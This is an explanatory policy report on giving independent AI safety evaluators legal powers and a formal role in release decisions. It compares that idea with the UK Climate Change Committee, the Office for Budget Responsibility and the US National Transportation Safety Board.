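# Giving independent AI safety bodies legal powers and a formal role in government decisions

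## What legal powers and independence mean for a safety body

An AI safety body assesses the risks of AI systems from outside the companies that build them. Some are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Others are private organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, which test new models before release. Most of them test models by agreement with the developer, who decides what to do about the results. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some developers have proposed giving these bodies legal powers and a formal role in decisions about which models companies may release.

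The proposals range from requiring ministers to respond to a safety body's advice to letting the body stop the release of an AI system. None of these powers is new. Aviation authorities ground aircraft, nuclear regulators license reactors, and British ministers have to reply publicly to their climate advisers. Much of the argument about AI draws on these older cases, but the comparisons can easily mislead because "regulator" covers bodies with very different powers.

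### Where the idea of an AI regulator came from

The idea reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman's first, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, was "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted tests that models would have to pass before deployment, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, asked for a safety review like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, and a monitoring agency with authority to recall products. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency, arguing that existing regulators could already act in their own fields and that the rules should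 address particular uses of AI. Altman wanted licensing for more powerful future models and told the senators that existing ones did not need it.

Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, also asked the Senate for a licensing regime, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed scheme for licensing frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licences and audits in a bipartisan framework for a law, which Congress has not enacted.

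Governments and companies agreed to something much milder that year. On 2 November 2023, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met the main AI developers at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the session, records a common view that new models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment, and that governments have a growing role in ensuring that outsiders do some of the testing. A UK government press release presented this as a move away from leaving the safety of models solely to the companies. The participants expressed a "shared ambition" but took on no legal duties.

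### Consent and statute

Bletchley-style testing depends on the company's consent. A statutory power is one that a legislature grants by law, and a body that has it can use it whether or not the company agrees. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of nineteen countries and the European Union, leaving out the United States and China. Eleven of the twenty had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office could act on its findings. AISI, for instance, has no statutory powers and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

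Testers who rely on a company's consent can start before a legislature has agreed on anything, and the company may show them more than it would show an inspector. But they also depend on the company. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers currently largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public hears. Schwab and colleagues note that evaluators report getting days with a model when they might want weeks.

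Suppose an outside evaluator has had a few days to test a new frontier model. Ten days before the release date, the evaluator concludes that the model seriously helps someone planning an attack on a power grid. The developer's safety team has read the same test results and disagrees, because it thinks a competent attacker could do as well without the model. Who has the power to act, and what can they do?

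When safety evaluation is voluntary, an evaluator cannot stop a developer from going ahead with a release on schedule. It can argue against the release, publish its findings if its contract allows, or warn a ministry, which may have no more power over the release than the evaluator has.

### The range of powers

A legislature that wants a different answer can choose from several powers. The table lists them roughly from weak to strong, with the usual arrangement for each.

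| Power | What the body can do | Who has to prove what | If the body does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommend a course to ministers or companies | The body has to persuade | The decision goes ahead without it |
| Demand information | Require documents, test results or access to a model | The body shows that the request falls within its remit | The company chooses what outsiders see |
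| Investigate | Question witnesses, inspect, run its own tests | The body has to support its findings | The company's account stands |
| Set standards | Write rules that bind every developer | The body justifies the rule and later has to show a breach | Companies follow their own rules |
| Approve | License or certify an activity before it begins | The company has to show that the activity is safe enough | The activity cannot begin |
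| Order corrections | Require a repair by a fixed date | The body has to show a fault or a breach | The fault remains |
| Stop | Delay, suspend, restrict or withdraw a product | The body has to show that the facts meet the legal test | The activity continues |

Approval is the odd one out. With every other power, a body that is slow, short of staff or afraid of a lawsuit leaves the company free to carry on. Under an approval power the same weakness holds the company back, which is why a licence requirement can bite harder than a power to stop, even though stopping sounds more drastic. (A legislature can blunt it by counting silence as permission after a set number of days.)

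American chemicals law shows how much the burden of proof matters. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict dangerous chemicals, but the agency first had to demonstrate an "unreasonable risk". By contrast, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the EU's chemicals law, REACH, requires companies to ensure that their chemicals do not cause harm. In 2009 GAO counted only five existing chemicals that the EPA had controlled by regulation in more than thirty years. The agency had tried to phase out most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a federal appeals court threw the rule out two years later for lack of "substantial evidence". According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, the EPA had also required tests on fewer than 200 of the more than 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when its reviews began in 1979. Bergeson and Engler (2026),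 in *TSCA Chemical Safety*, attribute the EPA's record partly to the lack of a mandate, since Congress clearly wanted the agency to deal with these chemicals but never required it to. Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

These figures show that a strong power can go almost unused for decades when the regulator bears the whole burden of proof. They count regulatory actions, not injuries, so they don't measure how many of the untested chemicals were dangerous.

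Moving the burden of proof to AI developers only works if someone has defined what counts as proof that a model is safe enough. Schwab and colleagues found that most of the provisions on testing in their sample name a kind of test but no passing mark. Without a passing mark, a safety body with the power to approve models would either block all of them or leave the real decision to whoever improvises the standard.

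British workplace safety law treats two kinds of order differently while they are under appeal. Under section 24 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, *Appeal against improvement or prohibition notice*, an employer can take an inspector's notice to a tribunal, which may cancel, affirm or modify it. An appeal suspends an improvement notice, which orders a correction, as the law firm Ison Harrison explains in *Health & Safety Compliance Appeals*. An appeal does not automatically suspend a prohibition notice, which orders a stop, according to *Types of notice*, the Health and Safety Executive's guidance for its inspectors. This difference could decide the outcome in the power-grid case, because if an appeal suspended the order, the developer could release the model before the appeal was decided.

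A legal power may also have a trigger, which is the finding or threshold a body must establish before it can use the power. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic put to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found "imminent catastrophic risk" from an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The harm would have to be on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A long blackout could plausibly meet the damage threshold. It is less clear whether the risk is "imminent" when the model is still unreleased and nobody has attacked anything, and the developer's lawyers would surely argue that it isn't. Governments do sometimes act under such time pressure, as with the US order that took Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

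### What independence consists of

A body can hold any of these powers and still be controlled by a minister or a company. An independent body is one whose appointments, funding, findings and publications have some stated degree of protection from both. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, divide legal independence into items that can be checked in a statute, including the length of the leaders' terms, the grounds for dismissing them, the source of the budget and when someone else can overturn the body's decisions.

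Most lists of what makes a body independent begin with how its members are appointed and removed, and US law on removal has just changed. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided in June, the US Supreme Court held that this protection was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that officials who exercise executive power answer to voters only through a president who can dismiss them. The three dissenting justices argued that the decision undid more than a century of settled practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress can probably no longer give this protection to members of any commission with executive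 power, which includes issuing rules for private parties and suing in federal court.

An American AI regulator that could block a release would almost certainly fall under that ruling. A body that only gave advice might not, since the Court left some room for agencies that exercise no executive power. So in the United States, giving a safety body more power now tends to mean giving its leaders less job security. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of that institution's distinct history, but a new AI agency would have no such history.

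Governments can also influence a regulator less visibly, through its budget. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, surveyed 48 regulators in 26 countries for *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) and found that 88 percent received their budgets one year at a time. The Regulatory Review's *Building Independent and Accountable Regulators* (2022) reports that about a quarter of regulators need the government's permission to recruit, and that more than a quarter can have their budgets changed mid-year without a vote in the legislature. Charging fees to the regulated companies frees a regulator from the finance ministry, but may give it an interest in the industry's prosperity.

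The right to publish matters most to safety bodies with few other powers, because without it they can only hope that someone listens to their advice. Kalkar and colleagues propose that every evaluation of an AI system end in a public statement of its scope, result and limits, with the full findings going to the company and an oversight body. This is meant to protect trade secrets while still making bad results public.

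A court that can overrule a safety body after reviewing its reasons threatens its independence much less than a minister who can overrule it for reaching conclusions they dislike. A government can also pre-empt the body's conclusions by changing its remit, which is easy when the remit isn't set by statute. AISI's mandate shifted twice in fifteen months, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

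Gilardi and Maggetti report a comparison of 16 European regulators in which legal independence explained only about 5 percent of the variation in how independent they were from politicians in practice. Sweden's financial regulator had strong legal protections but little real independence, while Germany's was more independent than its statute would suggest. With 16 cases, only a very strong link would have stood out, so this is weak evidence that statutes don't matter, but decent evidence that the statute alone isn't enough to judge a regulator's independence.

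### Capture and delegated assurance

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the interests of the industry it oversees, an idea that Gilardi and Maggetti trace to the economist George Stigler's 1971 work. It can happen without bribery. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, repeats a warning that the early government institutes needed good relations with the leading companies to get access to models, and that this need made them less willing to pursue harder enforcement. Kalkar and colleagues add that social ties can also lead to capture, since evaluators and company staff often share friends, career paths and views about which risks matter.

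A related problem arises with delegated assurance, in which a regulator lets the company, or someone the company pays, do part of the safety checking. Regulators have sensible reasons for this, since the company has the engineers and knows the product, and taxpayers are spared the cost. But it gives the checker a reason to please the company, and much depends on who chooses the checker. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a firm to undergo and pay for a review by an outside expert, so the demand at least comes from the regulator. In AI, developers usually choose the checker. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in their laboratories with privileges like those of employees, and Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings had already begun. They propose paying evaluators from a common fund instead. Without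 such an arrangement, the developer in the power-grid case is disputing the work of an evaluator that it chose and pays, and that presumably wants another contract.

### Three ways into a government's decision

A safety body that cannot give orders can still have a formal role in the decisions of those who can. The least demanding arrangement is a duty to consult, which requires the minister to ask for the body's view before deciding but allows the minister to ignore it. The duty is more useful when the minister asks early, because a minister who has already made up their mind can still technically comply by asking.

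A "comply or explain" rule goes further. The minister may still reject the advice but must publish reasons. This shifts a little of the burden of proof to the minister, who has to justify the decision to parliament, the press and other experts. The rule relies on embarrassment, so it is weak against a minister who doesn't mind public criticism. In a ten-day dispute, it works only if the law requires the explanation before the release.

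Under required consent, the minister cannot act unless the body agrees. The US Senate has this kind of power over the president's senior appointments, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate may be able to limit what an agency can do by withholding consent. The democratic objection to giving experts such a veto is that voters can remove a minister but not the experts. The effect of a veto also depends on which decision needs consent, because while the body is undecided, a release goes ahead if the minister needs consent to halt it but is blocked if the minister needs consent to permit it.

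## British advisers on climate and budgets whom the government must answer

British climate law combines a duty to consult with a comply-or-explain rule. The Climate Change Act 2008 committed the UK to long-term cuts in greenhouse gas emissions and created the Climate Change Committee (CCC), a small group of experts with its own staff, to advise ministers on how fast to make them. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances since 2010. Neither body can fine anyone, close a power station or block a decision. Yet ministers have followed the CCC's advice on every carbon target so far, and a prime minister whose government announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast resigned within four weeks. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the advisers themselves and how much to Parliament, the courts and the bond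 market.

### What the Climate Change Act requires

Carbon budgets under the *Climate Change Act 2008* each cap the country's total emissions over five years. Ministers must set each budget about twelve years before its period starts. Section 34 requires the CCC to recommend a level, with reasons, at least six months before the minister's deadline, and then to publish its advice. Section 9 requires the minister to take that advice into account before putting a draft order to Parliament. A minister who chooses a different level must publish the reasons. Both Houses then vote on the order.

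Each summer the CCC also reports to Parliament on whether the country is likely to meet its carbon budgets. The government must respond to the report's points by 15 October, though ministers can extend that deadline by order. The UK government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025) went to print on 29 October, two weeks after the default date.

The CCC is more independent in its advice than in its funding and leadership. Ministers may give it guidance and binding directions, but section 42 forbids them to direct the content of any advice or report. Section 40 lets them set the amount and conditions of its grants as they think fit. They also appoint the chair, and they left an interim chair in place for about two years after Lord Deben stepped down in 2023.

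The Act lets the CCC gather information but gives it no right to demand any. This gap is tolerable in climate policy because official statistics cover most of what the CCC needs.

### The seventh carbon budget, from advice to law

The CCC published its advice on the seventh budget, which covers 2038 to 2042, in February 2025. It recommended capping emissions at the equivalent of 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 87 percent below the 1990 level. *Analysis*, by the British energy think tank ECIU, points out that the government then had more than a year to examine the advice and was free to set the budget higher or lower. Meanwhile, the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee held an inquiry at the government's invitation and recommended accepting the CCC's figure.

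On 2 June 2026 the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, laid a draft order setting the budget at the level the CCC had recommended. Miliband (2026) told Parliament that the government had compared several levels in its own impact assessment and also preferred the CCC's. Because the order followed the CCC's advice, he did not have to give Parliament a statement of reasons for departing from it.

On 23 June the House of Lords approved the carbon budget order but voted by 61 to 60 to add a statement regretting higher energy prices, deindustrialisation and emissions moving abroad, according to the UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). Lord Deben, who had chaired the CCC for more than a decade, was the only Conservative peer to vote against the statement. The Commons approved the budget the next day by more than three to one. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) shows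 that every Conservative and Reform UK member who voted opposed it. The sixth budget, in 2021, had gone through a Commons committee without a full debate.

MPs voted on the target before they had seen a plan for reaching it. Under the Act, the plan comes after the target, and in July 2026 it had still not appeared. The Environmental Audit Committee had made detailed suggestions about delivery in each sector and about contingency plans, but according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026), the government would consider them only after Parliament had approved the budget. The CCC's advice therefore has the most influence over the target for 2038. It has less influence over the costly choices about boilers, cars and farms, because ministers make these later and separately, and can disagree with the CCC without rejecting its overall target.

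### Accepted targets and late delivery

The UK government's *Carbon Budgets* confirms that the fifth, sixth and seventh budgets match the recommendations of the Climate Change Committee (CCC). Ministers also followed the CCC's advice on the levels of the earlier budgets. In 2019, Parliament adopted the target of net zero emissions by 2050 within two months of the CCC recommending it.

This record is limited evidence of the advisers' influence, because an adviser who wants ministers to listen has some reason to recommend what they will accept. A minister who sets a limit for 2038 will also almost certainly have left office by then, so accepting the advice causes that minister little trouble, while rejecting it means publishing reasons and having an argument now.

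The government has been less receptive to advice about current policy. In June 2023 the CCC found credible plans for only a quarter of the emissions cuts that the law required. The government replied that October that it was "partly or fully acting" on 85 percent of the priority recommendations, but it was mostly pointing to existing commitments, according to edie's *Government rubbishes CCC's recommendations on airport expansions and fossil fuels*. It also openly rejected some of the advice. Holder's *'We have to be realistic'* quotes its objection to measures that would force families into "costly and burdensome changes to their lifestyles". A government with a duty to reply can evidently still list what it was already doing and refuse the rest.

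The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) measures plans against the UK's pledge, under the Paris climate agreement, to cut emissions to 68 percent below 1990 levels by 2030. Credible plans cover 44 percent of the reductions still needed, and plans with "some risks" cover another 15 percent. The rest is covered by plans that are insufficient or carry significant risks, or by no plan. The 44 percent can't be compared with the quarter reported in 2023 to measure ministers' progress, because the two figures refer to different targets. Emissions would have to fall almost twice as fast to meet the 2030 pledge.

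Britain has not missed a carbon budget. Emissions were 1, 14 and 15 percent below the first three caps, with some help from the post-2008 recession and the pandemic, and the country is well on track for the fourth. The CCC also finds credible policies in place for the fifth. It is worried about the sixth, for 2033 to 2037, because about three-fifths of the necessary cuts are covered by plans that are credible or carry only some risks. The 2030 pledge is more immediate, but it is an international commitment, not one of the Act's carbon budgets, so the Act's duties don't apply to it directly.

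It is uncertain how much of the fall in Britain's emissions the Act caused, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. CCCEP, a British climate research centre, judged the Act "instrumental" in advancing climate action but in need of reform in its review *10 years of the UK Climate Change Act* (2018).

### How the High Court enforced the Act

Campaign groups have sued ministers over their duties under the Act, but the CCC never has. Section 13 requires ministers to prepare policies that they consider will enable the country to meet its carbon budgets, and section 14 requires them to set those policies out for Parliament. Anyone with a sufficient interest in the matter can ask the High Court to check whether a minister has complied.

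Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project took the government to court after it published its Net Zero Strategy in October 2021. The case revealed that the policies whose effects officials had quantified added up to about 95 percent of the cuts needed for the sixth budget. Officials expected other policies to supply the rest, but had not told the minister how much each policy would contribute or how the gap would close. In July 2022 Mr Justice Holgate ruled that the minister therefore lacked the information to decide lawfully that the strategy would work, and that the report to Parliament also lacked enough detail. He gave the government until the end of March 2023 to produce a new one.

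The same groups challenged the replacement and won again in May 2024. This time the plan's figures added up, but only if every policy delivered in full. Mr Justice Sheldon held that the minister had assumed full delivery without proper information about the risk of failure. The government had to write a third plan, which it published in October 2025.

Both judges required ministers to know whether their plans were likely to meet a target that Parliament had fixed, and to explain to Parliament how they had reached that view. Neither held that a minister must follow the CCC or adopt any particular climate policy. The rulings do constrain ministers, because officials now have to show them figures and risks they might prefer not to see. The effect on policy is less clear. In its 2026 report the CCC found that the third plan projects slower cuts from road transport and buildings than the plan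 the court had rejected. The slower cuts may partly reflect more honest estimates, though the CCC also blames reduced ambition in some areas.

### Calls to repeal the Act

Only a handful of MPs voted against the Climate Change Act in 2008. The Commons Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Zero sum game* (2026) concluded in September that the political consensus behind British climate policy "has broken down", and attributed this to a gas price shock and pressure on living costs. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, had promised in October 2025 to repeal the Act if her party won a majority. Ward (2025), in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*, disputed her case for repeal. On 27 November 2026 she went further and announced that every Conservative candidate at the next general election must sign a commitment to repeal the Act (Self, 2026, *Badenoch orders Tory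 candidates to sign 'covenant' on leaving ECHR*).

A simple majority in Parliament could pass a single bill removing the CCC's right to advise, the government's duty to reply and the duties that the High Court enforced. A government could also weaken the CCC less visibly by cutting its grant. The campaign to repeal the Act suggests that the Act has some force, since few politicians would work to abolish a law that changed nothing. But the Act's opponents mostly attack the targets and their cost, so the campaign is weaker evidence of the advisers' influence.

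### The Office for Budget Responsibility and the 2022 mini-budget

Before 2010 British chancellors published their own economic forecasts and were tempted to be optimistic. In 2010 George Osborne handed the job to the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), and the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 established it in law. The OBR must produce at least two forecasts a year and judge whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal rules. It may not assess alternative policies, so it can report that a tax cut will widen the deficit but can't recommend a different tax.

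The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has a stronger legal position than the Climate Change Committee (CCC) in two ways. It has a right of access to any government information it reasonably needs, and the chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. The chancellor may disagree with the OBR's forecast, but must explain why to Parliament under the government's fiscal charter.

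Kwasi Kwarteng, who had been business secretary when the High Court ruled against the Net Zero Strategy, became chancellor on 6 September 2022. The OBR sent him a draft forecast that day and offered to update it for the announcement he was planning, but he did not take up the offer. On 23 September he announced tax cuts that would cost about £45 billion a year by 2026–27, on top of a very expensive scheme to hold down energy bills. He didn't call the package a budget, though it became known as the mini-budget, and no law required a forecast to go with it.

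Investors sold British government bonds and the pound. Sterling fell to a record low against the dollar on the next trading day, and the interest rate on thirty-year government debt rose by more than a percentage point within days. On 28 September the Bank of England began buying long-term government bonds to stop their prices falling further. Kwarteng lost his job on 14 October, his successor cancelled nearly all the tax cuts three days later, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, announced her resignation on 20 October.

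Leaving out the forecast probably made a risky policy look reckless, but the policy would likely have been in trouble anyway. The tax cuts were large, and the government hadn't said how it would pay for them. Interest rates were already rising around the world, and many pension funds had borrowed in ways that forced them to sell bonds as prices fell. Bank of England researchers later attributed a large part of the fall in bond prices to that forced selling. An OBR forecast would also have contained bad news, which might have frightened investors too. Still, the Treasury evidently thought the omission was hurting it, since on the first trading day after the announcement it promised an OBR forecast.

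Under the Budget Responsibility Act 2024, which the new Labour government passed within weeks of taking office, the Treasury must now ask the OBR for a report before announcing any "fiscally significant" measures. The fiscal charter defines these as measures costing at least 1 percent of national income in a single year. The mini-budget's tax cuts were well above this threshold. If a chancellor goes ahead without a report, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and produce its own as soon as it can. Temporary responses to an emergency are exempt. The Act contains no penalty, and a chancellor who ignored it could still announce the measures.

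Such an adviser also has to protect its reputation. In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility's forecast became accessible online before the chancellor delivered her budget speech, and its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned within a week.

### Who would enforce an AI adviser's advice

The CCC's progress reports offer some evidence that advice is weak without sanctions. Year after year they have found that the government's plans fall short, and the government has conceded little in its replies. Defenders of advisory bodies usually respond that publicity, courts and markets can punish a government that ignores good advice, and the British record partly supports them. The courts made ministers rewrite a climate plan twice, and the bond market helped to end a fiscal policy in under a month. But the court cases relied on a numerical target and a duty that Parliament had imposed on ministers,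 and the bond market reacted because investors stood to lose their own money. Giving an adviser a right to speak does not by itself create a similar legal duty or give investors a similar stake.

An AI adviser could rely on publicity if its statute let it publish and required ministers to reply. No statute required an answer when AISI wrote to the prime minister in November 2026. The CCC also benefits from regular hearings in Parliament. For example, the Environmental Audit Committee's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026) announced a September session on the CCC's 2026 report. But publicity would be harder to use in AI. The CCC can publish all its evidence, whereas an evaluator who has found that a model helps people attack power grids can hardly publish the details, so the public would have to choose between a vague warning and a confident denial from the developer.

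Courts would help only if Parliament gave them a legal duty to enforce. If a law created an adviser and required ministers to consult it, judges could check that the consultation took place. To get rulings like those of 2022 and 2024, Parliament would also have to impose a measurable duty, for instance that ministers keep a defined risk below a stated level. But nobody can yet measure AI risk the way statisticians measure tonnes of carbon dioxide. Courts are also slow. The first climate ruling came nine months after the strategy it found unlawful, a delay that is short relative to a carbon budget but far too long for a dispute over a model due for release in ten days.

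Markets are the fastest of these enforcers and probably the least reliable for AI. People who lend to the British government lose money when its finances deteriorate, so they want the OBR's assessment. An AI developer's shareholders would profit from a successful release, while most of the losses from a blackout would fall on other people. Strict liability or compulsory insurance could change that, and business customers might avoid a model after a bad report. Even then, a new AI adviser would first have to build a track record. Investors noticed the missing OBR forecast in 2022 partly because they had come to rely on its forecasts over twelve years.

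The most useful feature to copy may be the 2024 Act's rule that the adviser reports on a large decision whether or not anyone has asked it to. A comparable rule for AI would require an assessment of every model above some capability threshold, and would require Parliament to be told when a developer had gone ahead without one. The assessor would also need a right to information like the OBR's, but it would have to reach private companies, because they hold the facts about new models, whereas the OBR's right covers the government's files.

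## Accident investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board

Unlike the OBR, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has a right to demand information from private companies. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and many serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Its investigators can enter a crash site, inspect a manufacturer's files and question its engineers under oath. But the board can't write rules, fine airlines or ground aircraft. It publishes its account of what caused an accident and recommends changes. Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* explains that the board cannot order anyone to adopt these recommendations.

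### Why Congress separated the investigators from the regulators

The board began work in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA writes and enforces aviation rules, certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, so an investigator may well conclude that it helped to cause a crash. In those years, that meant blaming part of the investigator's own department.

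The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 separated the board from the Department of Transportation so that it could investigate without bias, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*. Congress reasoned in the Act's opening findings that the board would have to criticize other agencies and their officials, and that no agency could do this properly unless it was totally separate from them.

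Politicians still choose the board's members and set its budget. The president nominates the five members for five-year terms and the Senate confirms them. President Trump dismissed the vice chairman in 2025, and a later vice chairman's retirement could leave only three seats filled from October 2026, according to *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026). The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025) asked for $145 million and 445 staff, which is small for a body that handles about 2,500 accidents and incidents a year.

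### An investigation step by step

An airline must notify the board immediately after an accident. For a major accident, the board sends a "go team" under an investigator-in-charge, who divides the work among groups for subjects such as engines, flight recorders and air traffic control. The law lets investigators enter the site and do "anything necessary to conduct an investigation", and their work takes priority over other federal agencies' work. But if the event turns out to be a criminal act, the police or the FBI take the lead, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*.

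The board can issue subpoenas for documents and witnesses and ask a federal court to enforce them. It gets much of its technical help through the party system, which brings outside organisations into the investigation as participants. The NTSB's *The Party System* sets out the rules. The FAA is a party by law, and the board decides which others to admit, usually the airline, the manufacturers and the unions. Each party may send only people with useful technical knowledge, who report to the board's investigators during the inquiry. Lawyers may not take part. The parties check the factual reports for accuracy, but the board excludes them from the analysis and the writing of the final report. They can submit their own theory of the cause, and the board publishes it.

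This is a form of delegated assurance, and it has the usual weakness. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* describes a criticism that the board relies heavily on experts whose employers have a stake in the outcome. Some critics would rather it turned to government laboratories and universities. The board's main protections are that it keeps the analysis to itself and that the parties often have opposing interests. An airline has every reason to notice if a manufacturer's engineer overlooks a faulty part. The board can also expel a party. In 2018 it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash involving the company's driver-assistance system, because Tesla had published information about the crash before investigators had checked it. (Tesla said that it had withdrawn.)

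The board sometimes also holds a public hearing with sworn witnesses. It puts the factual reports, transcripts and other evidence in a public docket, so outsiders can check its conclusions against the evidence. Staff then draft a report, and the members debate it in public and vote on the "probable cause" and the recommendations. A final report usually takes 12 to 24 months, according to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*. In an emergency, the board can issue urgent recommendations long before that.

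### The duty to reply and the bar on using reports in court

Section 1135 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to answer each of the board's recommendations in writing. The Secretary must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and must give a timetable for anything it will adopt and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The board publishes every recommendation and reply in a free public database. For recommendations about airlines, the Secretary must also report to Congress each year on unfinished work, missed deadlines and refusals.

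This comply-or-explain rule is harder to evade than the similar duty on British ministers to answer their climate advisers, because the Secretary of Transportation has to answer each recommendation separately and the board then grades the answers in public. The board grades a response "unacceptable" if the agency disagrees, offers an inadequate alternative or takes too long.

The duty to respond doesn't extend to companies. The board also asks them to reply within 90 days, but they can ignore the request. In 2017 it sent recommendations about driver-assistance systems to six carmakers, and five answered. In February 2020 the board's chairman complained publicly that the sixth, Tesla, still hadn't replied after more than two years.

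A second rule, section 1154(b) of the same title, bars the use of the board's conclusions about an accident in lawsuits for damages. Without it, a manufacturer's engineers would know that helping the board find the cause might cost their employer a lot of money in court. Injured people and their lawyers can still use the investigators' factual reports, which contain the evidence behind the board's conclusions.

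### How often the board gets its way

The board has reported at various times that recipients adopt roughly 70 to 80 percent of its recommendations. That is high for a body that cannot enforce them, but it probably overstates the board's influence. The board itself judges whether a recommendation has been adopted, and a correction to one chart counts as much as new equipment for thousands of aircraft. The figure also doesn't reflect how long adoption takes. After two commuter trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the board began asking for systems that automatically stop a train when its crew misses a signal. Congress required them in 2008, after another collision killed 25 people in California, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

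Aviation has had similar delays. According to *Opening Remarks* (2026) by the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, the board first called for collision-avoidance equipment in all civil aircraft after a 1969 collision in Indiana that killed 83 people. Large airliners did not have to carry it until the end of 1993, after Congress had ordered it. In both cases the recommendation probably shaped the eventual law, but it took more deaths and an act of Congress to get the equipment installed.

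### The 2025 collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died.

Helicopters passed the airport on a charted path called Route 4, which had a maximum altitude of 200 feet. Investigators calculated that a helicopter at that height along the river's eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner landing on runway 33. On 11 March the board called this an "intolerable risk". In two urgent recommendations, it asked the FAA to close that stretch of Route 4 whenever the runway was in use and to find helicopters another route.

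Three days later the FAA deleted the stretch from its charts. It also stopped using the runway during the few helicopter flights it still allowed nearby. The board recorded that the FAA had done more than recommended. In response to the second recommendation, the FAA promised to develop a new route, and the board accepted that as an adequate start.

A three-day response would be quick enough even for the ten-day dispute over a frontier model. But the FAA had already restricted the airspace after the crash, so it was moving in the direction the board advised. The crash had also drawn national attention, and closing a short stretch of helicopter route was easy.

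The final report took just under a year, and its docket ran to more than 19,000 pages. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress the full analysis. Shortly before the collision, one controller was handling 12 aircraft, including both airplanes and helicopters. He told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the key words. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, so its crew would have believed they were below the altitude limit when they were above it. The helicopter pilots had said they could see the jet, but they were probably looking at a different one.

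After the midair collision over the Potomac River, the NTSB looked beyond individual error and asked why a moment's confusion between a controller and a helicopter crew was enough to kill 67 people. The probable cause, as quoted by KEYT, begins with the "FAA's placement of a helicopter route in close proximity to a runway approach path", then cites the agency's failure to review its routes and act on earlier recommendations. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army. The board could hardly have criticized the FAA so freely if it had still belonged to the FAA's parent department.

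### The warnings before the collision

The airport's controllers already knew of the danger. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or abolishing that part of Route 4. They made further proposals in later years, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation of why the FAA hadn't adopted them. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots were for ground traffic.

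The FAA also had radar data showing that, from January 2018 to February 2025, helicopters on Route 4 or the adjoining Route 1 came within 500 feet of an airplane 348 times. Nobody at the agency had used the data to look for such encounters before the crash. FAA rules required a yearly review of every helicopter route chart, but the agency could not produce records of any review for Washington.

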